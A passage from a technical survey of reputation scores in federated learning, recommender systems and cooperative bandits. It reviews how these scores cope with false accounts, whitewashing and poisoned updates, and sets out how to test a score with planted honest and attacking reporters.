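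Capping scores doesn't always stop an attacker from benefiting from false identities. Personalised PageRank rates members by how often a random walk from the trusted member visits them, and no score can exceed 1. Stannat and colleagues point out that an attacker with one extra account can still obtain unlimited work for a limited contribution by having the two accounts credit each other with enormous amounts.

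### Limiting the harm of each account

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, by Resnick and Sami, limits the damage false accounts can do instead of trying to identify them. It considers a recommender system that predicts whether a user will like an item and revises the prediction as other people's ratings come in. Once that user rates the item, the system can calculate how much each earlier rating reduced or increased the prediction's error.

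The influence limiter algorithm keeps an allowance for each account. The allowance starts at $c/n$, rises when the account's ratings reduce the error and falls when they increase it. The next rating can do no more harm than the allowance. An account's total harm can therefore exceed its total good by at most $c/n$, even if it builds up a good record before attacking, and $n$ accounts together can do net damage of at most $c$. These limits hold however few of the raters are honest.

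The limit also makes the system ignore much of the information from new honest raters. Suppose errors range from 0 to 1, $c$ is 1 and $n$ is 100, so that a new account has an allowance of 0.01. A simple way to enforce the limit is to give each rating a weight equal to the rater's allowance, up to 1. If an honest rater's ratings would each cut the error by 0.1 at full weight, the first one cuts it by 0.001. The allowance then grows by 10% with each rating, so the rater reaches full weight after 49 ratings. Protection against a million accounts would raise this to 145 ratings.

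Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost per honest rater is at most of order $\log(n/c)$, and that every system with the same protection must lose that much in the worst case. This happens because random guessers are sometimes lucky. Among a thousand accounts that answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one will get ten right in a row, and among a million, about one will get twenty, so an honest expert needs a longer record than that to stand out.

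The guarantee therefore holds only up to the number of accounts the designer planned for. A recommender built to withstand an unlimited number would have to discard everything honest raters contribute, which would make it useless.

The limiter also counts only the immediate effect of a rating. Resnick and Sami warn that an attacker could submit ratings that do little immediate harm but mislead later predictions. Most importantly, the method eventually needs the user's own rating. A federated learning server would need an equivalent, such as clean data for testing each update.

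### Two federated systems that admit strangers

*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2021) starts every reporter with a score of zero and resets negative scores to zero after each round, so a dishonest reporter gains nothing by returning under a new name. The paper uses "co-utility" to describe a protocol that participants follow because each does better by following it. Reporters pass on one another's updates so that the server cannot tell who wrote them, and randomly assigned reporters keep each reporter's score. The server judges an update by its distance from the centre of the batch. With 100 reporters, a good update raises the scores of its author and the first reporter to pass it on by 0.005 each, while a bad update lowers its author's score by 0.01.

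Newcomers can still contribute, because the server examines half of the updates from reporters with a score of zero and uses those that pass. It discards the other half unexamined, and the discarded share falls to zero at a score of 0.5. This is a sensible compromise for honest newcomers, but it weakens the defence against an attacker with many accounts. If false accounts pass on each other's updates, 200 of them get about as many updates examined as 100 trusted reporters do. With 300, the attacker would supply most of the examined updates, and the check relies on an honest majority.

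Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues simulated 100 reporters over 500 rounds. Ninety always sent good updates, and the other ten sent bad ones 80% of the time. The two groups' scores separated from the beginning. Once the system had settled, 80% of the updates that the server discarded without examining were bad. A bad reporter who reformed at round 100 caught up with the honest average at about round 360. They conclude that this slow climb discourages whitewashing and Sybil attacks, but the simulation included neither attack. An honest newcomer faces the same climb, and 260 rounds is longer than many training runs.

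Jia and colleagues tested false identities in their OpenCLAW-Nexus system. A newcomer starts with a score of 0.5 because its record begins with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. For its first 100 cycles, it cannot coordinate the combining of updates or vote on the most sensitive decisions.

In the experiment, 300 false accounts joined 1,000 honest machines in voting on whether to accept new models. The researchers measured how often the vote matched the correct decision, which they determined from public test images. Votes weighted by reputation were right 84.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% when each new account had to compute for five seconds before voting and 47.6% when votes depended on a fixed initial stake. A fourth system gave every machine an equal vote, and Jia and colleagues expect it to collapse as false accounts multiply.

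The ranking is plausible, but the alternatives were weak. Five seconds of computing for each of 300 accounts comes to 25 minutes on one processor, too little to deter an attacker. Jia and colleagues don't say how much stake each false account held, which determines how well voting by stake can work.

Established honest machines score a little over 0.85, so a newcomer's vote, at 0.5, counts for more than half of theirs, which is not the "near-minimal weight" they describe. The 300 false accounts would hold about 15% of the total weight. Approval takes 67%, so these accounts could pass a bad model or block a good one only if some honest machines also voted wrongly, which probably explains most of the remaining errors. With about 840 false accounts, the attacker would hold a third of the weight and could block every model.

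The starting score also rewards whitewashing. Unreliable machines ended up below 0.40, so each would gain by rejoining under a new identity at 0.5. The waiting period keeps a returning machine out of certain votes, but not out of training, where a higher score brings more work and more weight. Jia and colleagues tried other starting scores and found 0.5 close to the best, but they measured how many training rounds succeeded with unreliable machines, not how well the system handled false accounts.

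### Newcomers in bandit problems

In a cooperative bandit problem, a newcomer who knows nothing has to try the bad arms again. If participants keep arriving at a steady rate over $T$ rounds and each one starts from scratch, the group's total regret is of order $(M_0+T)\log T$, where $M_0$ is the number of participants at the beginning. In their 2026 paper on open membership, Xu and Klabjan give newcomers access to what the group has already learned. The regret falls to the order of

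$$\max\Big\{M_0,\ \log T,\ \frac{\log^2 T}{M_0}\Big\}$$

The last term disappears if nobody arrives or leaves. Ignoring constants, the bound for ten initial participants and a million rounds is about 19, compared with 14 million for newcomers who start from scratch. Xu and Klabjan also prove that any consistent algorithm (roughly, one that does reasonably well on every problem) has regret of at least order $\log T$ and at least order $M_0$, so there is little room for improvement.

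The earlier paper extends its analysis to a blockchain that anyone may join. Participants count as honest if they comply with the mechanism and malicious if they don't, and malicious participants may disrupt the others. How far this protects against false identities depends on how participants arrive. According to Xu (2026), in *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems*, the earlier paper models arrivals and departures as Poisson processes, which means they occur at random around a steady average rate. If one participant arrives per round on average, ten or more will arrive in the same round only about once in nine million rounds, but an attacker can open ten accounts at any time.

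The earlier paper also assumes that an arm gives every participant the same average reward. Xu's new paper drops both assumptions. Each newcomer brings its own estimate for every arm and a limit on how wrong the estimates can be. The group uses an estimate until the newcomer's observations of that arm are more precise. The regret bound grows linearly with the newcomers' initial errors.

Xu's formulation does not include dishonest participants, who could exploit the rule if newcomers stated their own error limits. With ten arms and 95% confidence, if an eleventh participant claimed that its estimates were within 0.05 of the truth, the group would rely on the newcomer's estimate for an arm until the group had about 5,600 observations of that arm. If the newcomer claimed to have no error, no amount of later data would replace its estimates.

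## Testing a reputation score before relying on it

A coordinator can test a reputation score for most weaknesses before anyone relies on it. It runs trials with its own planted reporters, some honest and some instructed to attack, so that it knows who is lying. The order of the trials matters because later trials use figures from earlier ones.

### Measure honest reporters first

In the first trial, nobody attacks, and the coordinator records each reporter's gap in every round. In the running example, the median of the seven honest reports is 0.50 and the largest gap is 0.04. Under attack, three liars can move the median by 0.015 in either direction, so the score has to tolerate honest gaps of up to 0.055.

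The trial should last as long as the real training will, because the differences between honest clients' updates change during training. Younesi and colleagues found that honest updates varied 2.3 times as much in early rounds as after the model had settled. A cut-off that suits the early rounds may therefore let attackers through later. When Che and colleagues plotted the updates of ten clients, two of them attackers, the attackers stood apart in round 5 but were mixed in with the honest clients by round 45.

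A small trial can't show that a filter rarely flags honest reporters. If the filter flags none of $n$ honest reports, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is still about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 honest reports with no flags. Repeated reports from one reporter provide less evidence than reports from different reporters, since the filter will probably treat them similarly.

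### Find the smallest lie that does harm

The harm from dishonest reports depends on how the result is used. Suppose the reporters in the example are estimating an arm worth 0.50 to compare it with one worth 0.51. Three liars who report anything above 0.51 push the median above 0.51, so the group picks the worse arm. Honest reports go up to 0.54, so no score based on gaps can reliably expose these liars without more data per reporter.

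If the other arm is worth 0.55, the liars cannot push the median that high, so a score adds nothing for a coordinator using the median. A coordinator using the plain average would need the score, because the liars could push the average past 0.55 by reporting more than 0.667. Those reports would be at least 0.15 above the median and far outside the honest range. A score is useful only against lies that would change the coordinator's choice under its aggregation rule and that still stand out from honest reports.

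With a trained model, the coordinator has to find this range by experiment, strengthening the attack gradually and recording the damage and the attackers' rank at each step. If the damage begins before the attackers rank last, the score will miss some harmful attacks.

A test has to measure the damage that the attack is meant to cause. In the mislabelling test by Che and colleagues, overall accuracy was about 60.5% with both plain averaging and their full defence, but the attack succeeded 47% of the time under plain averaging and 19% under the defence.

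### Run attackers who know the score

The planted attackers should know the formula, the cut-off and their own scores. At a minimum, the coordinator should try these:

1. An attacker who keeps its gap just inside the cut-off.
2. An attacker who reports honestly until its score is high and then lies.
3. An attacker who lies only every few rounds.
4. An attacker who leaves after a bad record and returns under a new name.
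5. An attacker who tries to become a validator or gives other reporters false ratings.

*A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning* (2025) calls a version of the second attack "cold-start deception". Its clients are lazy rather than malicious, and they train properly only until they have a good reputation. Che and colleagues describe an attacker who knows their trust formula and also behaves well until trusted, but they do not test one. Rahmati and Rahmati also assume that attackers know the defence, but they test only fixed attacks, such as reversed updates. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew their score uses an update's direction and size could craft updates to get past it.

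Their delayed attack is still informative because they plotted the scores. The attackers began in round 10 and their scores fell below 0.3 by round 30, while honest clients' scores stayed above 0.85. Some attackers partly recovered their scores around rounds 40 to 50 by temporarily sending honest updates. A trial should measure whether attackers' scores eventually fall and how much damage they do before then, which in this case was a period of up to 20 rounds.

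*RepuNet* (Marroqui Penalva, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what an attacker could do with the formula. The system has no server. Each node rates its neighbours on how similar their models are to its own, how many parameters they changed, how late their models arrive and how many messages they send, and it discards models from neighbours whose reputation is below 0.6.

The weight of each measure depends on how far it has moved from the neighbour's past average. In one example, a neighbour began sending poisoned models. Its similarity rating fell from 0.82 to 0.42, so the weight on similarity rose from 0.24 to 0.41. By the published figures, the neighbour's score for the round fell from 0.85 to 0.48. With the old weights it would have been 0.64, above the cut-off.

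An attacker who knows this rule could exploit it by sending poisoned models from the start, late at first and then on time. Punctuality would change more than any other measure, so it would get most of the weight, and the attacker's score would rise while its models stayed as harmful as before.

RepuNet nodes can also use their neighbours' ratings, which RepuNet assumes are honest. In the hardest trial, six of ten nodes sent poisoned models, but none gave false ratings. Suppose a node rates an honest neighbour 0.9 and gives equal weight to its own rating and the average of the others' ratings. If the two other honest nodes also give 0.9 and the six attackers give 0, the combined rating is 0.56, and the node discards the honest neighbour's models.

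The coordinator tests the choice of validators by having the planted attackers report honestly, or copy the last consensus, until they win seats, and then vote for a false result. It counts the honest seats in every round, because an average over many rounds could hide a round in which the honest validators lost their majority.

Each attack should also clearly damage an undefended system, because otherwise the trial can't show whether the defense works. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues tested RepuNet against nodes that attacked only every second or third round. The model's F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error and is 1 for a perfect model, was 0.680 and 0.688 with RepuNet and 0.683 in both trials without it. The researchers conclude that RepuNet may need a longer memory, but these attacks were probably too weak to test that, because the undefended models scored as well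 as defended models did under heavier attack.

### Compare with the same rule without scores

The fairest test of a reputation score compares results with and without it, using the same data, attack and robust aggregation rule. RepuNet's main comparison is with plain averaging, and the F1 score was 0.680 with RepuNet and 0.361 without. The attack began in round 7, but the first score is from round 8 and the second from round 11, so the undefended model had been poisoned for three more rounds. The abstract also reports F1 scores above 95% on handwritten digits, but no result in the paper's main comparison is above 0.69.

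Rahmati and Rahmati compare their method with plain averaging, the median and Krum. With 40% of clients reversing their updates, their method stayed above 94% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for Krum and 91.2% for the median. But their score measures similarity to a trimmed mean, and they don't report the trimmed mean's accuracy on its own. Some of the improvement may come from the trimmed mean or from limiting the size of updates.

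Che and colleagues tested their filters and score separately. The filters alone reduced the attack's success rate to 33%, while the score alone raised it to 67%, worse than no defence. Without the filters, the attackers had built up high scores early in training. Using the filters and the score together lowered the rate to 19%. Krum with the score allowed 21%, compared with 42% for Multi-Krum without it. But on photographs of surface defects, Krum with the score did worse (54%) than Multi-Krum alone (46%), so a coordinator can't assume that an improvement on one dataset will carry over to another.

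The trial also has to use the system as it will run. In Rahmati and Rahmati's published design, clients mask their updates so that the server learns only the sum, but the score needs each client's individual update, so the server can't follow both parts of the design.

### Count who gets flagged

A filter can catch nearly every attacker and still flag mostly honest people. In Bouchiha and Blanc's backdoor tests, the best filters caught about 97% of the attackers but also flagged about a quarter of the honest workers. Suppose a filter with these rates checks 1,000 reporters, of whom 50 are dishonest. On average it flags 286 reporters, 48.5 dishonest and 237.5 honest, so 83% of those flagged are honest.

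The result depends heavily on how many attackers there are. The table keeps the same error rates and 1,000 reporters.

| Share dishonest | Dishonest reporters flagged | Honest reporters flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 291 | 175 | 38% |
| 5% | 48.5 | 237.5 | 83% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 247.5 | 96% |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 249.8 | 99.6% |

The last row is closest to the phone networks that Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues considered in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022). They argued that attackers in large production systems would control at most 0.1% of devices, and found that simple defences that need little computation were enough at that level. Chen and colleagues made a similar argument in 2026, though it is weaker where anyone can open many accounts.

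When 5% of reporters are dishonest, the filter must wrongly flag no more than about 0.6% of honest reporters for nine in ten flagged reporters to be dishonest. Few filters are that accurate in one round, but the coordinator can wait for repeated flags. If honest reporters are flagged at random, only about 15 of the 950 will be flagged three rounds in a row, compared with 46 of the 50 attackers. If the filter keeps flagging the same honest reporters because their data are unusual, all 238 will still be flagged after three rounds. The coordinator can therefore tell whether the errors are due to chance or to unusual data by counting repeat flags in the trial without attackers. Waiting also lets an attacker who lies only every third round escape.

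For this reason, the coordinator should report the lowest score among honest reporters and how many times each one was flagged, as well as the averages. *A Lightweight Reputation-Based Mechanism for Incentivizing Cooperation in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Herath, Mahangade and Bagchi, 2025) reports honest and selfish clients separately, but only as group averages. In its system, each client records how often every other client answered its requests for a model, and how many of that client's models Multi-Krum kept. Clients can send only a few models per round, so they send them to the clients with the highest scores first.

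In the experiments, honest clients could send five models per round and selfish ones between zero and four. The selfish clients received fewer models and ended up with less accurate ones, and they did better the more they shared. This is good evidence that the system discourages free-riding, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that the system stops malicious clients, because no client sent a false model.

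The mechanism also can't distinguish a selfish client from an honest one with a slow connection. Herath and colleagues stress that real clients have different capacities, yet they gave every honest client the same capacity. Adding an honest client that can send only two models would show how much its score suffers. Similarly, Che and colleagues treat a persistently high error on a client's own data as a sign of poisoning, but an honest client with rare or difficult examples would also have a high error. They leave distinguishing the two to future work.

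### Watch for signs of failure

A reputation score that passes testing can fail later if the mix of reporters changes. The coordinator can keep a few planted reporters in the live system and check each condition the score depends on.

| Condition | What to measure | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest majority in the consensus | Distance between the consensus and a result from clean data or planted honest reporters | The planted honest reporters all rank low |
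| Gaps that do not overlap | How often a random honest reporter outranks a random planted liar | The figure falls below 100% |
| Strictly monotone score | Scores for test reports with steadily growing gaps | A larger gap gets the same score or a higher one |
| Suitable memory | Rounds between a planted liar's first lie and its exclusion | An occasional liar stays in, or an honest reporter is out after two bad rounds |
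| Costly identities | A bad reporter's score before leaving and after rejoining | Rejoining raises the score |
| Sound validators | Honest seats minus half the committee, and an independent recalculation of the result | The margin reaches zero, or the results differ |

In the running example with liars at 0.55, the second figure is 79%, counting a tie as half. This is well above the 50% expected from random ranking, but one honest reporter still ranks below all three liars.

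Honest reporters have to be the majority in each round, not just overall. Younesi and colleagues had 100 clients and used ten per round. If 30 of the 100 were dishonest and the server picked the ten at random, attackers would outnumber honest clients in about 4% of rounds, or about eight rounds in a run of 200.

### What recent evaluations tested

The table compares seven evaluations from 2025 and 2026. The last column shows whether the researchers recorded the scores in real runs or simulated them.

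| Evaluation | Reporters | Share of attackers | Attackers used the scoring rule? | Scoring or validation attacked? | Data differed? | Score curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marroqui Penalva and colleagues | 10 to 25 | 30% to 60% | No | No | Yes | Measured |
| Herath and colleagues | 20 and 50 | 25% and 20%, all selfish | No | No | Yes | None |
| Younesi and colleagues | 100 | 5% to 30% | No, but some imitated honest updates | No | Yes | Examples of typical clients |
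| Rahmati and Rahmati | 50 | 5% to 40% | No | No | Yes | Measured |
| Che and colleagues | 10 | 20% | No | No | Not stated | Measured |
| Bouchiha and Blanc | 20 | 30% | No | No | Tested both ways | Simulated |
| Truong and colleagues | 10,750 | Up to about 20% | No, but they knew the right answers | Yes, by shifting the outcomes that set the scores | Yes | Simulated |

None of the seven used an attacker that tailored its reports to the scoring rule. Sharma and colleagues had used one in an earlier test on an easy task. Attackers corrupted the scoring in only one evaluation, the simulation of Community Notes by Truong and colleagues, and the rater filter stopped working. Jia and colleagues tested false accounts that voted on new models but did not build up reputations first.

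The six federated learning evaluations are also small, and only two, by Younesi and colleagues and by Rahmati and Rahmati, tested with as few as 5% attackers. Che and colleagues had eight honest clients, so wrongly flagging one in a round gives a false positive rate of 12.5%. A trial that small can show that a score fails badly, but not that it is accurate enough for a network in which one reporter in a hundred is dishonest.
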